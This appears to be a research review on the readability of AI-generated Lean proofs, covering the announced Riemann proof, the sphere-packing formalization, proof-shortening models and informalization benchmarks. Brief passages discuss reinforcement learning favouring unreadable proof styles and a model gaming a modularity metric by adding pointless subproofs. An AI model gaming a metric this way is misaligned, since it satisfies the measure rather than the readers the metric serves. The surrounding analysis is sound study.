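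There is little evidence on whether the modules of the Riemann proof express ideas, and it isn't encouraging. The interactive map uses a classifier to assign each module to a field of mathematics based on the names in the code. The classifier agrees with a language model's reading of the same module only about half the time. This could be because the classifier is crude, or because many modules have no clear subject.

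### Search, notes and teams

Provers can work around a limited context window, and their methods mostly weaken the argument for human-sized lemmas. One method is retrieval, in which software searches a library for relevant results and puts them in the window. Human mathematicians have to remember that a lemma exists, so a natural statement and a sensible name help them. A search program can search through thousands of lemmas that differ in only one condition. According to Rubinstein, the main theorems of the original Riemann proof depend on 1,484,729 declarations. Lean generates many of these automatically, but no person could keep track of all of them.

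Retrieval hasn't always helped. Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2025), in *miniCTX*, gave models up to 20 definitions and lemmas retrieved from other files of the same project. On theorems that depended heavily on other files, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 34.88% to 39.53% but lowered a small specialized model's from 44.19% to 16.28%. The retrieved material seems to have distracted the small model from the file it was working in. Both models are old now, and a stronger one might ignore irrelevant material.

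Taking notes is a second workaround, and probably the most important one for explanation. Suppose a model reads the original proof one window at a time and writes 3,000 tokens of notes on each. The notes on all 261 windows come to 783,000 tokens, which fit in a single window. Reading the whole proof would cost about $2,100 at the price TrustList gives for GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 per million input tokens, provided each request stays below the 272,000 tokens at which the price doubles. A model can therefore read the whole proof despite its limited context window, but deciding what to write down is harder. Three thousand tokens on 67,000 lines leave out nearly everything, and the model has to choose what to include before it knows what the later parts will need.

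Some workarounds also produce a plan. In reply to Chaudhuri, a forum user described a method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove, in which a prover starts from an informal proof, turns it into a formal outline and fills in the gaps. The same user mentioned LEGO-Prover, which builds a growing library of lemmas that later proofs can use.

Splitting the work among a team of agents is another workaround, but teams tend to duplicate work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists, among the behaviours users may encounter, a coding agent that repeats existing code instead of merging it. In a proof, several agents might each prove nearly the same lemma because none knew that the others had. Limited context would then make the proof longer and less organized, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Even if agents write useful notes to each other, a reader may never see them. Jay reports that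 only one file in the original Riemann proof contains any comments.

### What models learn from human mathematics

Training data gives a reason to expect more human proofs whatever the size of the context window. Models learn to write mathematics from textbooks, papers and forum posts, and they learn to write Lean largely from Mathlib, where people choose the definitions and review the proofs. A model trained on this material should tend to reuse its names, lemmas and methods, so its proofs would at least be made of familiar parts.

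The Riemann proof supports this up to a point. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into 14 components. The proof's tools include theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds, all of which number theorists developed long before language models existed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A specialist therefore knows much of the vocabulary. But the guide also describes chains of about √x theta lifts, where x is the size of the primes involved and can be arbitrarily large. A specialist can know what one theta lift does without understanding why the proof chains so many together.

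A more direct test of whether models use human strategies comes from software verification. In *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025) hypothesized that models trained on human work prove things as people do, by combining steps they have already mastered. For example, a person or a model may see at once that a + b + c equals c + b + a, without applying the laws of arithmetic one at a time. The researchers tried to collect such steps and give them to CoqHammer, an automatic prover for the proof assistant Rocq that doesn't use a language model.

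Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a step-by-step prose proof for each of 2,394 theorems from four Rocq projects. It was then asked to generalize the steps into lemmas and prove those in Rocq. About half of the 8,714 prose steps survived this process, leaving 4,583 lemmas.

One of their examples concerns powers in a monoid, which is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. CoqHammer could not prove that x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x. The usual proof is by induction on n, which CoqHammer doesn't attempt. While proving that x² = x · x, Claude had used the fact that x¹ = x. Given this fact as a lemma, CoqHammer could rewrite the goal as x¹ · xⁿ = xⁿ · x¹. Both sides equal xⁿ⁺¹, so no induction is necessary.

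The lemmas raised the number of theorems CoqHammer proved from 880 to 998, an increase of 13.41%. The researchers divided the theorems into three groups and tested each group with lemmas from the other two, so CoqHammer wasn't just given the answers. Lemmas from a different model, OpenAI's o3-mini, helped almost as much. With both sets of lemmas, CoqHammer proved 1,019 theorems, more than with either set alone.

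This is good evidence that a model's prose proofs contain reusable steps, but weaker evidence that the steps are human. Fang and colleagues did not compare them with steps that people use, and a lemma can help CoqHammer without meaning anything to a reader. Any mathematician would recognize x¹ = x, but it is too small to count as an insight.

Their other comparison may matter more for explanation. When they asked Claude for formal lemmas without the prose step, they got 1,670 lemmas, 63.56% fewer than with it, and CoqHammer proved 936 theorems instead of 998. Writing the prose may simply have given the model more material to work with. Or the model's human habits may show up mainly when it writes for people, in which case they would be hard to find in a Lean file.

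Familiarity with human mathematics can also cause errors. One theorem in the collection deliberately assumed a false rule of logic, that if P implies Q, then not-P implies not-Q. The task was to derive a contradiction from it. Claude described the rule as a valid form of the contrapositive, which says that not-Q implies not-P, and refused to give a proof. It probably made this mistake because the correct rule is common in its training data and the false one is rare. A model explaining an unusual proof could similarly describe the standard argument that the proof resembles instead of the proof itself.

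### Learning from the file at hand

A prover's style can come from the text around a theorem as well as from training data, and the miniCTX experiments tested how much a prover picks up from that text. The benchmark has 762 theorems, half of them for testing, from six Lean projects, including a formalization of the prime number theorem and a textbook on writing proofs. Many depend on definitions that the models had not seen in training. Given only the theorem, GPT-4o proved 11.72% of the test theorems in up to eight attempts each. When it could also see the part of the file before the theorem, it proved 27.08%. Of two versions of a much smaller model, the one trained to use the preceding text proved 35.94%, and the one that saw only the current goal proved 19.53%.

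Hu and colleagues then took one file about entropy and varied how much of it they showed GPT-4o. With the definitions, it proved 9.41% of the theorems. Adding the statements of earlier lemmas raised this to 22.35%, and adding their proofs raised it to 34.12%. Lean needs only a lemma's statement to use it, so the proofs must have helped in some other way. The researchers conclude that the models learned strategies from the proofs and applied them to new theorems. Comments written for human readers made less difference. They helped the small model slightly, but when GPT-4o already had the proofs, adding comments lowered its score to 31.76%.

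A model working in a well-written human file should tend to continue in the same style. This should help somebody adding a lemma to Mathlib, but it should help less with a proof of 17 million lines, because once the project is under way, other agents have written nearly everything around a new theorem. If the early files are oddly written, the later ones will probably copy them.

Even in files written by people, the models didn't always work as a person would. On exercises from another textbook, success rates dropped substantially when the researchers disabled the powerful automatic tactics so that provers had to write out the reasoning, as the textbook's author intended.

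### When only acceptance counts

Developers train language models on human text, but they also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For formal proofs, the reward can be as simple as 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not a person can read it.

This doesn't mean that the model will abandon human style. Suppose it writes in an odd style with probability p and in a human style otherwise, and that these succeed with probabilities s₁ and s₂. In the simplest version of this training, the average push towards the odd style is proportional to

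p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂).

If both styles succeed equally often, the push is zero, and the model roughly keeps the style it learned from people, apart from random drift. If the odd style succeeds slightly more often, training keeps favouring it, however hard it is to read. The factor p(1 − p) makes the push very weak for a style the model rarely tries. Human training data therefore protects well against a sudden jump to an alien style, but less well against a gradual change in which each step is a little odder than the last.

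An odd style could have such an advantage if it is short, since a model that wastes fewer tokens can try more ideas. Some informal proofs that OpenAI published in July 2025 may be an example. They came from an experimental model that OpenAI said had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Readers noticed that the proofs didn't look like a chatbot's usual writing. They were terse, and most of the sentences were grammatically incomplete. In a similar style, Euclid's proof might read (this example is invented, not OpenAI's): "Take n! + 1. Prime p divides it. If p ≤ n, p divides n!, so divides 1. Impossible. So p > n. Done."

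Readers disagreed about why the proofs were so terse. Some thought that training had rewarded short answers because tokens are expensive. Others objected that shortening the final solution saves little, since it is a small part of everything the model writes. In that case the terseness might be a habit carried over from the model's private reasoning, where brevity saves more tokens. Others suggested that the system grading the proofs during training happened to favour this format. The most mundane explanation was that the model was a research prototype that OpenAI hadn't yet trained to write well.

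The last explanation, combined with a habit carried over from private reasoning, seems the most plausible. One reader pointed out that o3, an OpenAI model also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, wrote proofs in a much more ordinary style. So this kind of training doesn't by itself make a model's final answers odd, and developers can apparently restore a readable style afterwards. OpenAI published too little about the training to establish which explanation is right.

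The Olympiad proofs were also not as bad as they might seem. One reader observed that they resemble what a person might mutter while working on a hard problem. Human graders had to be able to follow them, which limited how strange they could become. The invented version of Euclid's proof above is ugly, but it explains better than the Lean proof in one respect, because it puts n! + 1 first, where a reader will notice it.

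A Lean proof has no such limit, and its length matters little to a checker. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, provides the original proof in the exported form that independent checkers read. The export is 61.6 gigabytes, which at four bytes per token would fill about 15,000 context windows of a million tokens each. One checker accepted it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

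The Riemann proof still doesn't clearly show how this kind of training affects style, because a person also made choices. Landymore reports that Alpöge chose length partly because he assumed he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. A few days later his colleagues asked for something else, and with Claude's help they produced an edition with extensive documentation and a reader's guide.

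## Why is proof-assistant output hard to read, and can it be cleaned up?

Machine-written Lean proofs can be much longer than prose ones. Seed-Prover, a theorem-proving system from ByteDance, took 4,357 lines of Lean to prove the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this proof is 16 times as long as the prose version, counted in characters. If a model reasons this way when only correctness counts, its reasoning may be as murky as the text, and it may have no clear explanation to give. However, short formal proofs can also be hard to understand.

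### A short proof without the trick

The AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. Problem 1 from 1984 is about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which each term is 1 more than the one before. The first 98 terms add up to 137, and the task is to find a₂ + a₄ + … + a₉₈.

The trick is to compare the 49 even-numbered terms with the 49 odd-numbered ones. Each even-numbered term is 1 more than the term before it, so the even-numbered terms add up to 49 more than the odd-numbered ones. The two sums total 137, so the answer is (137 + 49)/2 = 93.

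An OpenAI language model found a formal proof, which appears in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022). It is in an old version of Lean, and the statement supplies the answer, so the model only had to show that the sum is 93. The left-hand column lists all of its tactics in order:

| Tactics | Effect |
|---|---|
| `revert_all` | Moves everything given into the goal |
| `simp [finset.sum_range_succ]` | Writes out both sums term by term |
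| `ring`, then `simp [pow_succ, mul_comm, add_left_comm, add_assoc]` | Rearranges the terms |
| `simp [two_mul]` | Writes 2x as x + x |
| `rintro p`, then `revert p` | Names the sequence p, then drops the name |
| `simp [add_comm]` | Reorders sums |
| `intros p hp` | Names the sequence p again, and calls the rule for its terms hp |
| `simp [hp]`, then `ring_nf` | Reduces every term to the starting term plus a number |
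| `intros`, then `nlinarith` | Solves the linear equation that is left |

The OpenAI researchers remark that this proof is rather short compared with typical human formalizations. In *comparing formal proofs of aime_1984_p1*, betaveros printed the state of the proof between steps to find out what it does. The tactic `simp` repeatedly rewrites a goal using the facts in brackets. The fact `finset.sum_range_succ` splits the last term off a sum, so applying it repeatedly turns the two sums into lists of 98 and 49 terms. After `simp [hp]`, every term has become u₀ plus a number. The Lean version has an extra term u₀ because it counts from 0. The assumption is now 98u₀ + 4851 = 137 and the goal is 49u₀ + 2450 = 93, which `nlinarith` can prove.

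The left-hand column, which is all the model wrote, shows almost none of this. The numbers 4851 and 2450 don't appear there, and neither does the linear equation.

The comparison between even and odd terms is also missing, in this case because the proof doesn't use it. Instead, the proof writes everything in terms of u₀ and solves for u₀. A student might do the same, though she would probably use the formula for 1 + 2 + … + 98 instead of adding the numbers one at a time. The comparison is easier to reuse. If 2m terms add up to T, it immediately gives (T + m)/2 as the sum of the even-numbered ones. The model's proof would fail for a general m, because `simp` can't write out a sum of unknown length.

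### What makes a Lean file opaque

Like `omega` in the proof of Euclid's theorem, automatic tactics such as `simp` and `linarith` can finish a goal without showing how. Some take hints, which can be the most interesting part of a proof. For another AIME problem, the OpenAI model gave `nlinarith` four hints, each the fact that a certain square is not negative. The OpenAI researchers think choosing such hints takes mathematical intuition. But only two of the four were necessary, and a reader can't tell which two from the text.

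Superfluous hints and steps remain in a proof because they don't make it incorrect. A person tidying the proof would remove them, but a prover trained only to get proofs accepted isn't rewarded for removing them or for writing comments.

Another problem is that the steps can be too small or too large. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that one AI-written project contained proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2, as well as single proofs that ran to hundreds of lines. A human writing in prose would skip the trivial proofs and break up the long ones.

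Definitions can also make a file hard to read. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof-Refactor* that an agent may invent definitions for one problem when the library already has suitable ones. A mathematician who knows the standard concept then has to recognize it under a new name, without the lemmas that normally come with it.

### Automation that a reader can follow

Macbeth's comparisons suggest that using less automation is not the right remedy for hidden steps, though it is the obvious one. In the 2025 talk, Macbeth showed AI-written Lean proofs of competition problems beside versions cleaned up by hand. Each clean version could be described in a sentence or two of prose, such as "After clearing denominators, this is a linear equation." For a problem that asked for a proof that if √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2, then x lies in a certain interval, the clean version depended on a single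 intermediate fact, √(x + 1) < 7/4 − 2x.

Much of the AI-written text was irrelevant, which Macbeth attributed to the models failing to account for the full strength of `linarith` and `simp`. They spelled out steps those tactics would have handled anyway. In these cases, more automation, used well, would have made the proofs easier to read.

Macbeth's further point is that the style of automation affects understanding even after someone has removed the debris. An Olympiad problem from 1983 asks for a proof that, if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then

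a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Macbeth's solution starts from the expression

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)².

This expression can't be negative, because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and squares are never negative. Expanding it and halving the result gives the left-hand side of the inequality. Tactics do all the algebra, but the reader can see what they are for. If the text had only listed some squares as hints for `nlinarith`, the tactic would have had to find the combination itself, and the reader wouldn't have seen it. Automation is fairly harmless when it carries out a routine calculation that the text describes, and much worse when it also determines what to calculate.

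Macbeth describes proofs in this style as hard to write but easy to read. A reader may still wonder how anyone thought of the long expression. Macbeth had seen few AI-written proofs like this, and suggested that people rarely write them, so models have few to learn from. One useful tactic, `polyrith`, also replaces itself with its result, so it doesn't appear in finished files. The AI-written examples came from models that are now old, and current ones may use automation better.

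### Training a model to shorten proofs

Several groups have tried to automate the cleanup. An early system, ImProver (2024), prompted GPT-4o to rewrite a proof and showed it the intermediate goals and relevant library results. According to *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026), the user can choose what ImProver optimizes. Gu and colleagues found such methods ineffective on the very long proofs that newer provers write, so they trained a model, ProofOptimizer, to clean up these proofs.

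They had hardly any examples of proofs paired with simplified versions, but Lean can check whether a shorter version is still correct, and a program can measure its length. They broke the solutions of competition-style problems into 518,000 small theorems and discarded the trivial ones. An existing prover then found proofs for 145,000 of the rest. They trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on these proofs.

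The researchers trained it in two ways. In expert iteration, the model writes four simplifications of each proof, and Lean rejects the incorrect ones. The model then trains on the shortest correct version if it is at least 20% shorter than the original, and the next round starts from the shortened proofs. In reinforcement learning, a correct simplification that reduces a proof from length L to length L′ receives a reward of (L − L′)/L. Incorrect or longer versions receive zero reward.

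The researchers tested the model on machine-written proofs of 194 problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems, and 75 from PutnamBench, whose problems come from an undergraduate competition. The table gives the average reduction per proof. For all but the last row, a simple program had already removed steps that did nothing.

| Method | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
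| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one attempt | 24.3% | 5.5% |
| Expert iteration, one attempt | 49.0% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, one attempt | 63.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of 32 | 57.2% | 18.0% |
| Expert iteration, best of 32 | 72.3% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 32 | 70.9% | 21.1% |
| Expert iteration, eight rounds of repeated shortening | 87.9% | 57.2% |

In the last row, the model wrote 64 versions of a proof, kept the shortest correct one and started again from that one. It did this for six rounds, then did two more rounds with 1,024 versions each.

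These reductions are impressive, but they slightly overstate the method's effect because short proofs count as much as long ones in the average. The average length fell by 78% on miniF2F, from 334 tokens to 75, and by 45% on PutnamBench, from 1,468 to 811. Long proofs most need shortening, but they shrink less. With a much larger compute budget, ProofOptimizer cut Seed-Prover's Olympiad proof from 36,478 tokens to 20,506, which is still far too long to read with pleasure.

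### Is a shorter proof a clearer one?

Sometimes it is. Gu and colleagues' best example is a Putnam problem from 1968, which asks for a proof that the integral of x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1 equals 22/7 − π. ProofOptimizer shortened the machine's proof from 1,097 tokens to 76. The most prominent thing left is the identity

x⁴(1 − x)⁴/(1 + x²) = x⁶ − 4x⁵ + 5x⁴ − 4x² + 4 − 4/(1 + x²).

A human solution would show this too. The polynomial integrates to 22/7, and the last term to −π. In the original, the same identity was buried under nested intermediate claims.

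The AIME proof gains less from shortening. betaveros found a version with only four tactics, whose main line is `simp [finset.sum_range_succ, two_mul, h₀]`, where `h₀` is the rule that each term is 1 more than the last. This version is tidier and puts the two important facts next to each other. But it still writes out both sums, and a reader would need to run it, or know `simp` very well, to see what happens.

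Shortening can also remove information that helps the reader. Early strategy notes in *A Self-Hosted, Time-Budgeted Agent for Lean Proof Refactoring with an Open-Weight Model* (2026) advise a model to inline any `have` that a proof uses only once. A `have` line states an intermediate claim. In the Lean proof of Euclid's theorem, this advice would remove the lines stating that p divides n! and that p divides 1, which are the main steps of the argument. The optimizer in *Par for the Proof* (2026) tries to replace the last steps of a block with a single tactic such as `omega` or `simp`. The result may be shorter and faster to check but less informative.

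ProofOptimizer's measure of length ignores comments, so the model isn't rewarded for adding or keeping them. Using a different measure doesn't automatically help. *ImProver 2* (2026) can optimize for modularity, measured by the number of tactics that create subproofs, but a model could raise that number by adding pointless ones, so the prompt has to forbid "artificial or superficial modularity".

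Fu and colleagues tested an agent that restructures proofs instead of aiming to shorten them. It picks out meaningful fragments of a proof, designs more general lemmas to replace them, proves those lemmas and rewrites the proof to use them. They compared it with Claude Code, which had its own instructions for tidying Lean proofs. On 12 proofs of 2025 Putnam problems, their agent scored higher for human readability (4.26 against 3.99), even though it cut fewer words (4.5% against 8.3%). On 96 older Putnam problems, it again scored higher (4.18 against 3.67), but this time it also cut more words.

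So readability and length can change independently. But the scores are weaker evidence than token counts, because a language model assigned them. When people reviewed 28 of the problems, they agreed with the model about which version was better 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The new method also adds mathematical annotations at the end, which may account for part of its advantage. If so, that is useful to know, because annotations are much easier to add than good lemmas.

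### The sphere-packing formalization

Unlike competition proofs, the formalization of Maryna Viazovska's work on sphere packing has to fit into something larger, and the complaint about opacity there was mostly that it makes a proof hard to reuse. In 2016 Viazovska proved that no packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions is denser than an arrangement called E₈. She and Sidharth Hariharan, a student, began formalizing the proof in 2024. They wanted the result to be readable and reusable as well as correct.

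Early in 2026 the company Math, Inc. told the project's team that its AI system, Gauss, had finished the formal proof. Gauss had worked from the project's blueprint, a detailed human-written plan, and about 20,000 lines of existing Lean. In five days it brought the total to 80,000 lines, which a later pass reduced to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues, who include a member of Math, Inc., report that generating the proof was easier than cleaning it up. Gauss also formalized the 24-dimensional case, as Math, Inc. announced in *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Together, the two proofs run to roughly 200,000 lines.

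In Lean Zulip's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), the number theorist Chris Birkbeck, a member of the project, used an AI tool to list the new definitions in the eight-dimensional code. It found 161, mostly very basic, such as a name for the set of complex numbers with positive real part. Almost none had an API, a set of lemmas that lets people use a definition without looking inside it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that such definitions arguably make life worse, because the only way to prove anything about them is to unfold them. Birkbeck found one definition with a small API, but Mathlib already had a more general version of that definition.

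The best-known form of the objection is that the proof "exposes no intelligible interface". The phrase comes from Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy*, in a summary of the mathematician Alex Kontorovich's account of learning to formalize mathematics, though people have attributed it to Kontorovich. Bessis quotes Kontorovich's own term for what is missing, "canonization", which means turning a one-off formalization into general, reusable library mathematics. This can change the definitions and even the statement of a theorem, and Kontorovich calls it "extremely difficult and time-consuming". Bessis concludes that formal mathematics will split into an intelligible layer and a layer of "Mathslop", which people know to be correct but have never understood.

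An anonymous commenter on Hacker News replied that "the proved theorem is the API". This is partly right. People wrote the key definitions and the main statement, so another project can cite the theorem without reading Gauss's code. But another commenter pointed out that a theorem is easy to use only if its definitions match everyone else's. Citing the main theorem also doesn't help someone who wants a result from the middle of the proof, and such results were part of the reason for the project. In a passage from *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* quoted on Hacker News, Avigad (2026) calls the formalization on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted that Viazovska was right.

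In the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the project's maintainers praise the code but say it falls short of their standards, and they invite volunteers to help them and Math, Inc. improve it. An exchange between Birkbeck and Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. shows why this work needs people who know the subject. Gauss had proved a general result about modular forms, a kind of function that the proof relies on. The shortening pass deleted the result because the sphere-packing theorem didn't need it. But to a number theorist it was one of the more valuable things in the file. Birkbeck wanted it for Mathlib, and Poiroux put it back within the hour.

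Few researchers will do this work without an incentive. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) argues that mathematicians who report AI-found results should supply a formalization, but it doesn't require a canonized one, because producing that takes such specialized knowledge. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) describes a compromise in which the team formalized its papers only to verify them, but built the supporting library more carefully, at a pace that let people understand and trust it.

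### The text and the argument

The formal sphere-packing proof is hard to read mostly because of how it is written, since Viazovska's paper and the blueprint already explain the mathematics. Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating how closely Gauss's code follows the intended argument. Better lemmas, fewer duplicates and some comments would make the proof much easier to read without changing its reasoning.

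Cleaning can also work when no human proof exists beforehand. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) describes solutions to problems from a well-known list in group theory. The AI system Aristotle first found the solutions in Lean, and the researchers translated them into ordinary prose and sent both versions to the list's editors and the people who had posed the problems. After a solution was accepted, they reorganized and documented its code, partly by hand and partly with Aristotle. The proofs evidently contained arguments that people could follow, however readable the first Lean files were.

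The steps a tactic hides can often be recovered too. betaveros mentions a setting that makes Lean print every rewrite `simp` performs. For the AIME proof, this produces a very long list of tiny steps, which is the least helpful kind of restatement. But the plan behind them is simple, and betaveros describes it in two sentences. A model could plausibly do the same, since it can run the proof and look at the intermediate goals.

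Editing the AIME proof can't recover the even-and-odd trick, because the proof never used it. An editor would have to replace the argument with a different one. *LEVER* (2026) reports a related finding about "topical impurity", roughly the use of ideas from outside a theorem's own subject. Qualities that depend on a proof's strategy are best optimized while the prover is still searching, because the strategy is usually fixed by the time a clean-up tool receives the file.

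A model that has to explain the AIME proof can either describe the expansion into 98 terms, which is accurate but teaches the reader little, or present the even-and-odd trick, which explains much better why the answer is 93 but is a proof that Lean never checked.

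## How well do models explain formal proofs when tested?

The simplest test is to give a model a proof that Lean has accepted and ask for it in prose. There is reason to expect good results, since *AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for formalizing research mathematics, notes that models translate formal mathematics into prose far more reliably than the reverse. A formal statement contains every hypothesis, and its proof names each fact it uses unless it relies on automatic tactics like `omega`, so the model usually only has to put these into words. But this is only a reason to expect accurate restatements, which may not explain the proof. The AIME proof, for example, contained everything Lean needed but not the trick that a reader would want.

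### Summarizing from the bottom up

Hattrori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, describe a method that puts each tactic into words and then summarizes the results along the structure of the proof. Their small example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Mathlib, x is even if x = r + r for some r. The Lean proof goes as follows:

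1. `intro` supplies numbers r₁ and r₂ with a = r₁ + r₁ and b = r₂ + r₂.
2. `have` states an intermediate claim, that a + b = (r₁ + r₂) + (r₁ + r₂).
3. Three uses of `rw`, a tactic for rewriting, prove this claim by rearranging the right-hand side, replacing a and b, and moving brackets until the two sides match.
4. `exact` finishes the proof by giving r₁ + r₂ as the number that, added to itself, makes a + b.

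Software runs the proof and records the goal before and after each tactic. The researchers wrote templates with gaps for every kind of tactic. The one for `intro` is "Assume that … From now on, we will show that …", and a language model fills the gaps with the new assumptions and goal. The model also receives prose descriptions of the library theorems each step uses, so it can write "addition is associative" instead of `Nat.add_assoc`.

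The software then arranges the sentences in a tree. The three `rw` sentences go under the `have` sentence because they prove its claim. The model summarizes that branch into a short proof of the claim, then combines this with the sentences for `intro` and `exact` into a proof of the theorem. In a longer proof, it repeats this process at each level, working up the tree. Each round drops some detail, so the researchers compare the process to a sieve. A simple proof goes through fewer rounds, so more trivial detail remains.

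The tree is close to the one in Hamami and Morris's account of plans, but it comes from the Lean file, so it is only as good as the file's intermediate claims. The AIME proof has no `have` lines, so its tree would be flat and the method would have no branches to summarize.

### What the 86% measures

To test the method, the researchers took 17 proofs from the opening sections of a Japanese calculus textbook and formalized them by hand in Lean, keeping the structure of the originals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini then turned the Lean versions back into prose. The researchers had listed 108 key points from the textbook proofs, consisting of the variables introduced, the intermediate claims and their proofs, the theorems cited, and methods such as proof by contradiction. The model's prose captured 87 points fully and 11 partly, and it missed 10 or got them wrong. With half credit for the partial ones,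 the score is 86%.

The figure therefore measures how much of a textbook proof is preserved when it is translated into Lean and back into ordinary language. It covers restating the proof and much of its plan, but not insight, because none of the key points concerns why the method works. The material is first-year calculus, and people formalized it to follow a human proof, so it is far easier to explain than a long prover-generated file not meant for human readers.

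When the model received all the sentences at once, without the tree, it scored 83%. The difference is only 2.5 points out of 108. But 4 of those 17 outputs contained reasoning that wasn't in the original or had serious logical faults, and none of the outputs made with the tree did. The score mostly doesn't reflect these problems because it measures whether the right content is present, not whether wrong content is present too. One output made without the tree, a proof that the greatest lower bound of the positive real numbers is 0, cited a "prior conclusion" that this bound is at least 0, which it had never reached. Hattrori and colleagues think the tree helps by keeping each input short, which fits the concern that models get worse as their input gets longer.

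They also checked 1,242 sentences for individual steps from 38 proofs. The first author judged 89% correct and found false information in 5%. Without the templates, only 54% were correct, mainly because the model left out necessary information or added unnecessary remarks. In *SaltBench* (2026), an agent explained its own Lean code for software tasks, and 39 of 915 sentences were false, a share similar to the 5% found with the templates.

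Proofs in this collection average about 33 steps. If errors were independent, only about one such proof in six would have no false step. Yet the finished proofs had no serious errors, so the model must have dropped or repaired most of the false sentences while summarizing. This helped here, but a model that repairs what it reads could also change an unusual argument into a more familiar one.

### Two proofs from Mathlib

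Proofs in Mathlib have no prose originals to compare with the generated versions, so Hattrori and colleagues show a few examples without scoring them. One is Mathlib's proof of Euclid's theorem. The generated version reads well and begins with "Consider the number n! + 1", which makes the main idea more prominent than it is in the Lean code. It doesn't explain why anyone would consider that number. The model had also surely seen many versions of this proof in training.

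A more revealing example is a theorem about balls in a normed space, which is a vector space where vectors have lengths. The closed ball of radius r around x contains the points at distance at most r from x, and the open ball contains those at distance less than r. A point is in the interior of a set if all points close enough to it are also in the set. The theorem is that, for r ≠ 0, the interior of the closed ball is the open ball.

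The hard case is a point y at distance exactly r from x. The Lean proof uses the line through x and y, whose points have the form x + c(y − x), with y at c = 1. A point on this line is in the closed ball only if c is between −1 and 1. If y were in the ball's interior, points with c slightly larger than 1 would also be in the ball, which is impossible. A single call to `simp` supplies this contradiction in the Lean file.

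The generated prose reaches the claim that 1 would be an interior point of the interval from −1 to 1, then moves on to a routine inequality without noting that the claim is absurd. It covers most of the steps but misses the point of the argument, which an automatic tactic hides in the formal proof.

The prose also states the theorem for every metric space, where points have distances but there may be no lines. That version is false. In a space with two points at distance 1, the closed ball of radius 1 around either point contains both, and so does its interior, but the open ball contains only the point at its center. *AIProver* lists omission and drifting paraphrase as the usual failures of informalization, and this output has both.

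Hattrori and colleagues call their Mathlib results high quality. That seems fair for Euclid's theorem but generous for this one. GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and a current one might well do better.

### Provers that write prose by design

Templates are much older than language models. The survey *Proof Assistants for Teaching* (2025) describes a 1996 system, Proverb, that could write out proofs at a level of abstraction the user selected. Ganesalingam and Gowers went further in *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (2013) and designed the prover itself around the explanation. Their program solved elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces, using only moves a person might make. Each kind of move had a template for its sentences, and a second pass removed repetition.

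Gowers posted five problems on his blog, each with solutions by the program, an undergraduate and a PhD student, and asked readers to comment on the writing. Nobody suspected that a computer had written any of them. When he later revealed that one had, and asked readers to pick out the program's solutions, about half chose correctly, compared with the third expected from guessing. Readers generally preferred the human solutions, though. One complaint was that the program explained how it chose values like δ = min{η, θ}, where a mathematician would simply state them. These readers evidently found such detail tedious in an easy problem, although it can help a reader see where an idea came from.

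Edward Ayers's thesis, *A Tool for Producing Verified, Explainable Proofs*, applied the same approach to Lean 3, an earlier version of Lean. His program, HumanProof, helps a user build a proof from human-like steps and produces prose and a proof term for Lean's kernel to check. Mathematicians who compared the formats generally preferred HumanProof's to plain Lean. Their comments suggested that intuition and signposting helped them most to understand a proof.

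*Symbolic Informalization* (2026) continues this line of work with Informath, a rule-based system that translates formal text into prose without a language model. When fixed rules generate both the prose and the proof from the same steps, the prose can't present a different argument from the proof. But it can only express what the formal steps contain. Ganesalingam and Gowers got readable text because their program had found the proof through steps a reader could follow, and their approach offers little help with a proof that another prover found by brute force.

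### Choosing the steps that matter

Intuition and signposting depend on knowing which steps are important. *ProofTeller*, a 2025 benchmark by Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, tested whether models can identify these steps. It gave models complete, correct proofs and set three tasks: picking out the key steps, summarizing the reasoning, and explaining the result in a short message to a particular kind of reader.

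Most of these proofs come from ontology reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from a store of facts and definitions, and the rest come from a logic for events over time. None come from mathematics, and the benchmark is very far from research mathematics. Some proofs classify cell lines for a tenth-grade student, some classify recipes by allergens and diet for a sixth-grade student, and others warn a drone pilot of danger. The proofs average between 17 and 25 inferences, depending on the subject, and the longest has 75. They contain no surprising constructions that need motivating, so the benchmark tests restatements and plans but not insight.

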